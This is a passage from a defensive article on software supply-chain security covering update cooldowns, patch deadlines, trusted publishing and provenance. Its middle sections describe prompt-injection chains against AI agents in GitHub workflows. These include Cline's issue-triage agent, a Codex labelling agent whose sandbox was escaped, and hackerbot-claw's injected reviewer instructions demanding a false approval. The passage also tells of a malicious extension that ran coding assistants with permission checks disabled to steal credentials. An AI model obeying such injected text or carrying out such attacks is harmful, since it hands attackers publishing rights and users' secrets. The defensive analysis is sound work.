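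Security fixes need an exemption, since an attacker could exploit the flaw during a three-day wait. Dependabot's default delay doesn't apply to security fixes. A developer of Renovate, another update tool, says in Lobsters' *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* that it also proposes security updates immediately. Somebody in the same discussion worried that an attacker could label a malicious version as a security fix. Others replied that the tools rely on a published security advisory, which a maintainer has to approve. That is an obstacle, but perhaps not for an attacker who has taken over the maintainer's account.

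Genuine fixes can also miss the exemption. If a fix comes out before its CVE number, as some of rclone's do, a tool that relies on advisories may treat it as a routine update and hold it back. Maintainers can reduce this risk by publishing the advisory with the release, even if the CVE number comes later. pnpm, Yarn and uv also let users override the wait for a single package.

### When to install at once and when to wait

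A simple model helps to compare the two risks. Suppose that:

- *h* is the number of unpatched machines, out of 100,000, that attackers break into each day
- *p* is the number that a harmful release would damage if everyone installed it at once, averaged over many updates
- *H* is the time it takes the world to discover half of the harmful releases that are still undiscovered.

If everyone waits *T* days, the expected number of damaged machines is *hT* + *p* × 2^(−*T*/*H*). The first term grows with each day of waiting, and the second shrinks as people discover and withdraw bad releases.

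The table uses invented inputs. One release in 1,000 is harmful to every machine that installs it, so *p* is 100. *H* is one day, and a break-in does as much damage as a harmful release.

| Break-ins per day among 100,000 unpatched machines | Install at once | Wait 1 day | Wait 3 days | Wait 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no security fix) | 100 | 50 | 13 | 1 |
| 5 (a flaw that is hard to reach) | 100 | 55 | 28 | 36 |
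| 100 (a flaw under attack) | 100 | 150 | 313 | 701 |

If an update contains no security fix, a longer wait is always safer. With five break-ins a day, the best wait is just under four days, because after that the extra break-ins outweigh the harmful releases avoided. Above *p* × 0.69/*H*, which is about 69 break-ins a day here, even a short wait does more harm than good, so with 100 a day it is best to install the update immediately.

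Faster detection makes a short wait more attractive. If *H* is three hours instead of a day, the dividing line rises to about 550 break-ins a day. In the bottom row of the table, the best wait would then be about seven hours, which would cut the expected damage from 100 machines to 49. This supports a staged rollout that takes hours, at least where problems show up quickly.

The model assumes that attacks begin at release and continue at a steady rate. If attackers needed two weeks to build an exploit, *h* would be zero for those two weeks and a seven-day wait would add no risk of attack. Exploits that are ready within hours remove that safe period, but they don't make every flaw dangerous, since *h* also depends on whether attackers can reach the machine and want to attack it.

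Both risks can also be worse than the averages suggest. A harmful release may hit all of an organisation's machines on the same day, as CrowdStrike's did, which is a reason to update them in groups even when the average favours speed. If updates are delayed, an attacker who breaks into one machine may use it to reach the rest of the network. Some harmful releases stay hidden for months, so waiting a few days does not protect against them.

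An organisation can also lower *h* while it tests a fix, for example by taking a server off the public internet, as PaperCut advised its customers to do.

### Official deadlines and advice

Many organisations take far longer to install updates than any of the waits in the table. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The median full repair took 43 days. Practitioners in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* blame the delays on incomplete records of which machines an organisation has, slow approvals, fixed windows for making changes and the difficulty of testing updates safely.

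The list belongs to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets patch deadlines for civilian federal agencies. Its 2021 rule generally gave them two weeks to repair any newly listed flaw. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) replaced that rule on 10 June, partly because AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. The new deadlines depend on four questions:

- Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
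- Is the flaw on the list of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total or only partial control?

Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) summarises the resulting deadlines. Agencies have three days to fix a listed flaw that gives total control, and must also check whether anyone has already broken in. They also have three days for an unlisted flaw if the machine is exposed and the attack is easy to automate and gives total control. Most other listed flaws get 14 days, and some lesser ones get 60. If none of the four conditions applies, the fix can wait until the next major upgrade. Agencies must meet these deadlines from 7 December 2026.

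The first three questions are a rough way to estimate *h*, and the fourth concerns the damage from a break-in. None covers how likely the patch is to break something. *CISA directive highlights risk based vulnerability management*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that agencies can contact CISA if a patch is very difficult to install. They can also get more time by taking the machine off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA releases binding operational directive on prioritizing security updates based on risk*.

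At one large agency that CISA examined, only 1% of the flaws needed a repair within three days, and 60% could wait for an upgrade. If other agencies are similar, the rule should free up staff for the urgent cases. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list, wrote on LinkedIn that he expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

A three-day deadline may fall more than three days after the fix is released. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA gave agencies until Thursday 29 October to address the flaws. That was eight days after the fixed versions came out. The NSA's later outage can't be blamed on CISA's deadlines, because the directive that sets them doesn't apply to national security systems.

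Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has issued advice instead of deadlines. On 1 May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of urgent updates as AI uncovers flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. He advised them to start with internet-facing systems and to automate updates where possible, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. SC Media reports that cloud services and internal systems come next. The NCSC also recommends installing updates by default, so that organisations need a reason to delay one. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* says the agency makes an exception for safety-critical systems.

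### Machines that can't be updated quickly

Safety-critical systems are an exception because a bad update can injure people. A factory may be able to stop a controller only during a planned shutdown, and a hospital often can't install a Windows patch on a scanner until the scanner's maker has tested it. Many cheap connected devices receive new firmware only if the manufacturer chooses to produce it. Xiao and colleagues expect such equipment to become more exposed as exploits become easier to produce.

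The owner often can't change the waiting time, so the practical option is to lower the daily risk of a break-in. In the model, a device that waits 90 days for its maintenance window, with a daily risk of 5 in 100,000, has a total risk of about 450 in 100,000. If the owner moves it to a separate network and this cuts the daily risk by 90%, the total falls to about 45 in 100,000, less than half the table's figure for installing an untested update immediately. The 90% is also invented, and isolation works less well for devices that have to exchange data with many others.

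Owners can also switch off the vulnerable feature, limit which computers may connect to the device and watch for unusual traffic. If equipment no longer gets updates, the NCSC recommends replacing it or restoring vendor support. SQ Magazine's *NCSC Warns UK to Prepare for AI-Driven Patch Wave* reports that the agency also wants automatic updates switched on for embedded devices. That seems sensible for a home router, which nobody is likely to update by hand and can usually restart at night without harming anyone.

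## How can an AI agent in the build system give an attacker the right to publish?

An AI agent can give an attacker the right to publish if it reads text from strangers, can run commands, and shares a machine, a token or stored files with the job that releases the software. The project behind the coding assistant Cline ran such an agent in early 2026. Someone then published a tampered version of Cline with one of the project's credentials, although nobody has publicly confirmed that the attacker gained access through the agent.

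### Why build systems are exposed

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request in most public projects. Many projects respond automatically through GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI/CD service. The maintainers write workflows, which are files that list the steps to run when a given event occurs, and GitHub runs them on a temporary machine. One workflow might test each pull request, while another might publish a new version every night, which requires a publishing credential.

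Projects usually protect themselves by withholding secrets, and permission to change the project, from any workflow that runs outsiders' code. GitHub's ordinary trigger for pull requests works this way. Another trigger, `pull_request_target`, runs a workflow with the project's own permissions so that it can, for example, label an outsider's pull request. If that workflow also fetches and runs the outsider's code, the code gets the same permissions.

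An AI agent gives attackers a way round this safeguard that requires no code. Maintainers use agents to sort issues and review pull requests. More than 10,000 public workflows use Anthropic's agent for GitHub, according to *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper for the monitoring company Datadog. A workflow often puts the text of an issue into the agent's prompt, next to the maintainers' instructions, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes the issue so that the agent treats part of it as an instruction. An agent that can only choose a label can at worst choose the wrong one, but an agent with a command line can run the attacker's commands on the build machine.

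Newer models resist injection better, but not completely. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 40.7% against the older Sonnet 4.5. Both models were released in early 2026 or earlier. Opening an issue is free, so an attacker could realistically make 100 attempts.

### The Cline compromise

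On 21 December 2025, Cline added an AI agent to sort new issues. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this setup within days. His *Clinejection* describes an attack chain that began with the text of one issue and ended with the credentials for publishing Cline.

Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands. Khan tested this attack on a copy of the repository, using an issue title that asked the agent to install a supposed helper tool first. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.5, installed it every time. Installing a package can run scripts that come with it, so the attacker's code would run before the agent could inspect it.

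That was not yet enough to publish anything, because Cline had limited the workflow to reading the repository and writing to issues. But GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages and other files in a cache for reuse, and workflows on a project's main branch shared one cache, whatever their other permissions. An attacker who controlled the issue-sorting workflow could therefore replace files that the nightly release job would later load and run. *The Monsters in Your Build Cache* (Khan, 2024) had described this danger well before Cline added its agent.

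The nightly job held credentials for npm and for two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension. Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the nightly credentials could publish production versions too. An attacker who copied them could publish a production release without approval.

Khan reported all this privately to Cline on 1 January and tried three more times to reach the company. After 39 days without an answer, he published his findings, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. Cline's *Post-mortem* explains that staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. He told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked everything.

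On 17 February somebody used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. It was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads (The Hacker News, 2026). The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, so the damage was slight. It could have been much worse, because the chain also exposed the credentials for Cline's editor extension, which had more than five million installs. Cline found no unauthorised releases of the extension.

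No one has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. Cline explains how an attacker could have used the agent, but not whether the thief did. Khan noticed failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that looked like the work of his own cache-poisoning tool, but he couldn't tell how the intruder had got in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) presents the agent's flaw as the route. That is the most likely explanation, but the published evidence doesn't confirm it.

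One change at any of these points would have broken the chain:

| Weak link | Change that would have broken it |
|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Run it only for trusted contributors |
| The agent could run commands | Let it only read the issue and suggest a label |
| The release job used a shared cache | Download packages afresh for each release |
| Nightly credentials also worked for production | Publish nightly versions under a separate name and account |
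| Nobody acted on the report for 39 days | Monitor the security inbox and switch the agent off on 1 January |
| Cline deleted the wrong token | Check that the old token no longer works |

The first four changes would have helped only if the thief got in through the agent. Revoking the right token would have prevented the 17 February release no matter how the thief got it. Cline has since replaced its stored npm token with trusted publishing, which uses short-lived credentials.

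*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a similar chain of exploits at OpenAI. The researchers began with a prompt injection against an agent that labelled issues for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. This agent ran in a sandbox, but they escaped from it, read secrets from the machine's memory and then poisoned the cache. They ended up controlling the pipeline that publishes Codex's official npm package, which developers download millions of times a month. A sandbox is therefore not a safe substitute for keeping secrets off the agent's machine.

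### hackerbot-claw and the Trivy takeover

In late February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking workflows in well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and claimed to have scanned about 47,391 repositories, according to SC Media. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) lists seven targets.

Most of the attacks exploited ordinary mistakes in workflows and did not depend on the target using an AI agent. Some workflows ran code from the attacker's pull request with the project's permissions. Others inserted a branch name or file name into a command, so an attacker could run their own command by putting it in the name.

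Reports disagree about how many attacks succeeded, mainly because they require different amounts of proof. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts three projects where the attacker's code definitely ran: Trivy, awesome-go and Akri. Datadog's own account adds a fourth. A Microsoft project is a probable fifth, because a step that should take milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes. At RustPython, the machine started to process the injected command but failed because the command was encoded incorrectly. Sharma's report gives totals of four, five and six in different places.

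Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security, suffered by far the most damage. One of its workflows loaded a build step from the pull request's copy of the project, despite a comment in the workflow that code from pull requests was never executed. The workflow also had access to a token that worked across Aqua's whole organisation. The attacker stole the token on 28 February and was using it 19 minutes after the workflow ran. Cohen reports that within 45 minutes the attacker had made the repository private, deleted 97 releases and published a malicious version of Trivy's editor extension. This happened before the March attack in which somebody overwrote Trivy's version labels.

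The extension started any of five AI coding assistants it found on the developer's computer, with their permission checks switched off, and prompted them to collect passwords and keys. Cohen found no public trace of victims, but the extension could have sent the data by routes that leave no public trace.

The attacker's code ran at Datadog but did little damage. The workflow could write to the repository, and the attacker used this access to add a harmless branch. Company-wide rules prevented changes to the main branch and release tags, and the attacker could not reach any important secrets.

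The attacker also tried prompt injection. Ambient Code's platform used Claude Code to review pull requests, and the attacker replaced the file of project instructions that the reviewer reads. The new instructions were to alter a page, commit the change and post a false approval. The reviewer, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected the injection and warned the maintainers. When the attacker tried a subtler version 12 minutes later, it did the same. The workflow allowed the agent only a few commands, so it would have blocked the commit anyway. But the agent could post comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

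Datadog's issue-sorting agent rejected two injections as well. These refusals are encouraging, but most of the attempts were crude, openly telling the agent to ignore its instructions or vandalise something. The title that worked in Khan's tests looked like a routine set-up step, and a careful attacker would probably copy that approach.

Cohen concludes that a person was directing hackerbot-claw and using a language model to do the work. The account once pushed a change 11 seconds after copying a repository, which suggests automation. But someone also started the account's own workflows by hand ten times, in four sessions at fairly regular hours, and the choice of targets seemed deliberate.

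### prt-scan

A second campaign, prt-scan, attacked far more projects with less success. Wiz's *Six Accounts, One Actor* traces it through six GitHub accounts from 11 March to 3 April 2026. The attacker opened more than 500 malicious pull requests, over 475 of them in 26 hours, all aimed at workflows using `pull_request_target`. Fewer than 10% succeeded, mostly against small hobby projects where the stolen credentials soon expired. The attacker still compromised at least two npm packages, with 106 versions between them, and stole some longer-lived cloud keys.

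Wiz thinks the attacker used AI because the later pull requests came quickly and included files tailored to each project's programming language. Some files were in the wrong language, though, and the attacker didn't seem to understand GitHub's permissions, since several stages of the attack needed access that the stolen tokens rarely had. Larger targets, including Sentry and NixOS, blocked the attack with simple measures such as requiring a maintainer to approve workflows for first-time contributors.

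### How much did AI add?

The mistakes were old. Cipriani (2026), in *GitHub Actions is a trap*, points out that Trivy's workflow matched almost word for word an example that GitHub had warned against in 2021. Anyone could have used a script to search for such workflows before language models became good at it.

A fast campaign doesn't need AI either. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, describes at least 83 posts to 61 repositories in September, most of them within 43 minutes, a higher rate than prt-scan's. Each post contained a hidden command that would run only if a workflow pasted the text into a shell script, a technique that needs no language model. Researchers found evidence in only two cases that the command ran.

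AI probably reduced the work these attackers had to do, since a model can read an unfamiliar workflow and adapt the attack to it. hackerbot-claw used five techniques in a few days, which would have been a lot of work for a skilled person. But its high success rate may be due as much to the choice of targets as to the model, and there is no similar campaign without AI to compare it with.

AI made a clearer difference on the defenders' side, where it added a new weakness. A project that avoids the older mistakes of running a stranger's code or pasting a stranger's text into a command is still open to attack if its AI agent reads issues and can run commands. Cline's workflow is an example, because the same issue title would have been harmless text without the agent.

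### Package names that models invent

An agent can also bring in hostile code without prompt injection. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker can register one of these invented names and wait for somebody to install the package.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming requests each in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against npm and PyPI. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages did not exist, depending on the model. The best models of 2024 did about as well, but open-weight models have improved a lot, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for DeepSeek V3.2, the one in the new test. Much smaller models still do badly. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), a DeepSeek model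 with 1.3 billion parameters invented 39% of the packages it named.

All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. The registries' rules block some of these names. So far, attackers don't seem to have exploited invented names much. Of 2,282 such names, 25 were registered within about six months, and one of those is known to have contained malware. Researchers or defenders may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them.

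The 25 registrations don't fully measure the danger, because Churilov counted a package as real if it existed before the model mentioned it, which leaves out any name an attacker had already registered. Churilov did find at least 23 suggested names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. That test included requests designed to provoke mistakes, so the share may be lower in normal use.

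Checking that a package exists is therefore not enough, and a cooldown doesn't help if the attacker registered the name weeks earlier. A build job is safer if it installs only packages from a list that a person has reviewed. The list matters more when an agent installs the packages, because it may install one before anyone has looked at the name. Churilov didn't test agents, and agents that look up a package before using it may make fewer mistakes.

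### What to keep away from the agent

An agent that reads untrusted text should have no secrets, no write access and no cache shared with release jobs. These limits are meant to ensure that when an injection does succeed, the attacker gains nothing useful.

Hamsen and colleagues give an example of an agent that labels pull requests. One step writes the pull request's title to a file. The agent can only read that file and write its answer to another. A later step accepts the answer only if it is one of three permitted categories, then applies the label using a token that the agent never receives.

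Applying the label in a separate job on a different machine would be safer still. In one of the prt-scan attacks, a program left running in the background captured a cloud key that a later step had loaded. The Open Source Security Foundation advisory *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026) likewise recommends separating test workflows from release workflows.

The agent usually still needs one secret, the API key billed for its model use. It should have its own key with a spending limit. Private source code also counts as a secret. Levi's *GitLost* describes how a public issue could make GitHub's own agent service reveal data from an organisation's private repositories.

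GitHub now enforces parts of the rule automatically. Since June 2026, its standard tool for fetching code has blocked the most common dangerous use of `pull_request_target` unless the project opts out. The block doesn't cover scripts that fetch the code in other ways, or workflows triggered by comments (GitHub, 2026). Workflows that outsiders can start can now read the main branch's cache but not write to it (GitHub, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). This closes the direct route from Cline's agent to its release job. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* points out that an attacker might still get in through a trusted workflow that processes outsiders' text and can write to the cache.

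Following the rule makes agents less useful. A maintainer has to read each written reply or proposed fix before it goes out, because a program can't easily check these the way it can check a label against a list. An agent can still run commands to reproduce a bug, but only on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, which somebody has to set up. New contributors may wait hours or days for a person to approve their first workflow. Release builds also take longer without a cache, though only by a few minutes, according to Khan.

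## Who, or what, should be allowed to publish a release?

For widely used software, publishing should require both a build by one named workflow and approval by a person whose login that workflow can't use. Many projects still rely on a stored token that can publish without either. Trusted publishing replaces the token with short-lived credentials, but in 2026 attackers bypassed it by running their own code inside an authorised workflow.

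### Why one stolen token is enough

A stored token works for anyone who has a copy. The registry can check that the token is valid, but not whether the maintainer or a thief is using it. Copies sit in CI/CD settings and on developers' laptops, and some end up in build logs. Many of these tokens also bypass two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a second proof of identity at login, because an automated job has nobody present to provide it.

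Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), exploited this on npm in September 2025. When somebody installed an infected package, the worm searched their machine for credentials. TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* explains that the worm then used those credentials to publish infected versions of other packages that the victim could change. Those versions could infect anyone who installed them.

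Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025) reported more than 500. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* gives more than 700 for the same wave.

Attackers have reused the design several times. A second wave came in November 2025, and a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud appeared on 11 May 2026 in TanStack, a family of web development packages. It reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI within 48 hours, according to VentureBeat. Akeyless' *npm Just Killed the Skeleton Key* reports that later in the campaign, attackers used a single stolen token to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in 22 minutes.

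The next large worm, ChainDrop, began on 4 August with keyv, a storage library. *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) counted 444 infected packages in under four hours. The worm ran from an install script. npm 12 had stopped running such scripts by default a month earlier, but many machines presumably still had an older version. On 8 October another variant infected a release of the Tensorlake package. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that its targets included cloud credentials and configuration files for Anthropic's Claude.

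### Trusted publishing, step by step

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023 and npm followed in July 2025, according to Petri's *GitHub Announces New Security Updates to Block NPM Supply Chain Attacks*. It works like this:

1. In the package's settings, a maintainer records which repository and which workflow file may publish.
2. When that workflow runs, the CI/CD service gives it a signed identity token. The token names the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag.
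3. The workflow sends the token to the registry, which checks the signature and compares the contents with the stored rule.
4. If they match, the registry grants a credential that can publish that package for a short time.

npm's form for the rule has no field for the branch, so a project that wants to release only from its main branch has to set that limit in a GitHub environment, a group of protections that the rule can require. A package can have up to ten rules. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) explains that a workflow needs to match only one of them, so a single loose rule can allow a release that all the others would block.

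Trusted publishing stops a thief from copying a token out of the build settings and using it elsewhere months later. But Optimism points out that the attacker who published malicious versions of Axios in March 2026 used a token from a maintainer's laptop, and that such tokens keep working after a project adopts trusted publishing. Maintainers also have to switch on the npm setting that refuses these tokens.

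The OpenJS Foundation raised this problem when it judged trusted publishing not yet ready for critical projects. It also warned that someone who took over a maintainer's account could edit the rule or turn it off. npm has since made that harder by preventing tokens that skip 2FA from changing a package's maintainers or publishing rules (GitHub, *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026).

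Trusted publishing doesn't protect a package if hostile code runs inside the authorised workflow, as happened at TanStack. The attacker opened a pull request that ran code with the project's permissions and poisoned a shared cache, much as in the chain Khan found at Cline. When the release workflow loaded the cache, the attacker's code read the identity token from the machine's memory and published the packages itself. Rapid7 records 84 malicious versions of 42 packages published in about six minutes, with no change to the release workflow's file.

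The TanStack attack contradicts npm's documentation, which says these credentials "cannot be extracted or reused". The documentation's sample workflow turns off package caching, which would have closed the attacker's route. But it also installs dependencies, runs tests and publishes in a single job, so any hostile dependency runs where it can request an identity token. It is safer to build in one job and pass the finished file to a second job that only publishes. Hostile code in the first job could still alter that file, but it couldn't publish versions of its own, like the 84 published in the TanStack attack.

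### What provenance establishes

The registry knows which workflow published a package, but users also need a way to check. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) explains that PyPI can't simply show them the workflow's credential. Provenance is a signed record, which anyone can read, of the source, workflow and builder that produced a file. Several separate tools and standards contribute to it:

- An in-toto attestation is a standard format for the record. It identifies the file by its hash, a fingerprint that changes if any byte changes, and attaches a claim, such as which commit the builder used. The format doesn't make the claim true.
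- Sigstore signs the record without a long-lived key that somebody could steal. The workflow presents its identity token and receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and a public log records the signature. This establishes which identity signed the file, and when.
- SLSA's build levels describe how far to trust the builder. Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to keep builds from affecting each other or reaching the signing key.
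- A reproducible build gives exactly the same file whenever someone repeats it with the same source and tools. An independent party can therefore confirm that the published file matches the source, although the source itself may be malicious.

The malicious TanStack packages had genuine provenance naming the right repository, workflow and branch. VentureBeat described it as SLSA Level 3, but SLSA (2026) replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2 and that a Level 3 service would have prevented the cache poisoning. That seems right, since Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from putting files in another's cache. On GitHub, however, a project reaches Level 3 by using a shared workflow, so it must trust whoever controls that workflow.

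A better build system wouldn't have stopped ChainDrop's first release. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account, added malicious files to keyv's main branch and immediately made a release. The provenance was valid because the workflow had built the package from that branch. The worm then spread using stolen npm credentials, according to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*. SLSA's newer Source Track addresses the first step by recording whether a change went through the required review.

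Provenance is more useful against a simpler attack, in which a thief uploads a version from a laptop. If the project always publishes from its build service, that version will lack the usual record, and a registry or user can reject it. The records also help investigators. Martin-Jones reports in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that after attackers compromised the Python package Ultralytics, responders used its attestations to trace what had happened.

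Monitoring can catch some of what provenance misses. Both TanStack workflow runs failed because a test found a problem, but by then the malicious packages were already public. SLSA suggests sending an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which would have revealed the attack within minutes.

### When the maintainer is the attacker

In the xz backdoor of 2024, the person who published the malicious code was authorized to publish releases. xz is a compression library found in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes in 2021, while other accounts, probably part of the same operation, pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. By 2023 Tan was publishing releases.

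Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on some Linux servers through their remote-login program. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than usual. By then, the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux distributions.

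Tan had hidden the harmful code in compressed test files in the public repository. The instruction that activated it was only in the release archive, which Tan packaged separately. Building the archive automatically from the repository would have left that instruction out, and comparing Tan's archive with the repository would have revealed it. But a reproducible build that started from Tan's archive would still have included the backdoor.

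Tan could also have put the instruction in the repository, where other people would have been more likely to notice it. So automatic builds and provenance make rogue maintainers work more openly, but don't stop them. The operation took more than two years of work on a single project. AI agents could do the same on many projects at once, so a long record of helpful contributions is probably becoming weaker evidence of good intentions.

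### What a person's approval adds

npm made staged publishing generally available on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack. As GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes it, the workflow uploads a version to a queue, and nobody can install it until a maintainer approves it with 2FA. The workflow's own credentials can't give that approval. Had TanStack's rule allowed only staging, the 84 versions would have waited in the queue, where a maintainer would probably have noticed that nobody had asked for them. ChainDrop's first release would have stopped there too, unless the attackers also had the maintainer's npm login.

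A passkey or hardware security key is a safer second factor than a one-time code because it works only on the genuine website, while an attacker can trick somebody into typing a code into a fake one. npm is phasing out one-time codes, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). A key that the maintainer has to touch also prevents malware or an AI agent on their laptop from approving a release unnoticed.

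npm requires approval from only one maintainer, so it wouldn't have stopped somebody like Jia Tan. A project can add a second person by having one maintainer approve the workflow run and another approve the staged version. That is impossible for the many packages with a single maintainer, who might instead ask someone from another project to act as release partner.

Staging also leaves time between upload and publication for a malware scan or an independent rebuild. npm now disables the approval button until its scan finishes, but scans miss some malware. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four releases containing an already documented version of the worm got past npm's scanning in September.

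Delaying a release can also put users at risk. nuqs' *Staged publishing for supply-chain security* mentions a version that was left staged for a month. If that version had contained a security fix with public source code, attackers would have had a month to study it. An ordinary release could wait a fixed number of hours, while two people could approve an urgent fix for immediate release.

Trusted publishing doesn't by itself separate test releases from production ones, and Cline's nightly builds lacked that separation. npm now allows a different rule for each workflow, but a rule can't limit a workflow to certain version numbers, so nightly builds still need a separate package.

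### When nobody can read every change

Suppose AI agents write most of the 300 changes in a release, and a person needs ten minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take 50 hours, so someone with one hour could read only six. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, faced a similar problem after attackers used credentials stolen in the TanStack campaign. Its staff carried out 2,300 reviews to look for unauthorised changes in a single repository. The company froze all non-critical changes for eight days, according to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026).

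Approval of such a release can't mean that a person has judged all the code to be safe. But it can still confirm several things that take only minutes to check:

- Somebody on the project meant to release this version now.
- The file came from the expected commit, and an independent rebuild matches it.
- A person has read every change to the build scripts, workflow files, dependencies and install scripts.
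- Somebody can explain any new binary files, such as the test files in xz.

These checks would catch most of the attacks described here, because the worms and the xz backdoor all left traces in one of these places. They wouldn't catch a subtle flaw deliberately added to ordinary code. A second AI model can look for such flaws, but it may miss the same ones as the first, and hostile text in the code could manipulate it. Its findings should inform the decision but not count as an approval.

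npm also lets maintainers process staged versions in batches, as the instructions from npm explain. Anyone who looks after hundreds of packages will need that, but it makes it easy to approve a version without looking at it.

An AI agent with commit rights should have its own account, so that logs distinguish its work from a person's. It should not be able to do any of the following alone:

- merge its own changes into the branch from which the project builds releases
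- change workflow files, release scripts or the list of required reviewers
- move an existing version label to different code
- approve a release
- create tokens, add maintainers or change the publishing rules.

The repository and registry have to enforce these limits, because a prompt injection can override anything in the agent's instructions. Robinson recommends requiring review of every change to workflow files, whoever wrote it. Applying the same rules to people would also have hindered the ChainDrop attackers, who could add code to keyv and release it from one hijacked account. But the rules would have helped little if that account could also turn them off.

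### Replacing every credential after a break-in

An attacker who keeps even one working credential after a clean-up can attack again. Trivy's maintainers disclosed the February theft on 1 March 2026 and replaced the project's credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. Trivy has a GitHub action, a ready-made step that other projects use in their workflows. On 19 March the attacker redirected 76 of the action's 77 version labels, and all seven labels of a related action, to code that stole credentials.

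The attacker also used a service account to start Trivy's release automation, which published a malicious version of the scanner. The team contained the attack about three hours later, according to Aqua Security. Trusted publishing alone would not have prevented that release, because the account was allowed to start the genuine workflow.

Mondoo identifies a second weakness in the replacement. The team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, and the process took a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used an old token to read the new secrets, though it isn't known whether this happened.

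Grafana Labs had a similar experience. Its build machines ran the malicious TanStack code at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, about a minute after the attacker began publishing it, so even a one-hour cooldown might have prevented the infection. Staff replaced the credentials they believed the attackers had taken but missed one. Three days later the attackers started using it to copy the company's repositories. They then demanded a ransom, which Grafana refused to pay.

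Revoking tokens first can cause further damage. The SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) warned that revoking a stolen token triggers ChainDrop's destructive code, and Cross reports that the Tensorlake worm deletes the user's home directory in response. A safer order is:

1. Disconnect the infected machines, and keep them for investigation.
2. List every credential those machines could read, and any others that these could have read or created.
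3. Revoke all the old credentials before issuing new ones, even if releases have to stop for a while.
4. Test that the old credentials no longer work.
5. Check the logs for accounts, tokens or workflow changes that the attacker left behind.

Trusted publishing shortens the list in step 2 because there is no stored publishing token to replace.

### Registry rules and adoption

npm has tightened its rules in stages since the first Shai-Hulud worm. GitHub's *npm security update* (2025) introduced the 90-day limit in the table, and GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025) announced the end of the older tokens. The last change comes from GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

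| Date | Change at npm |
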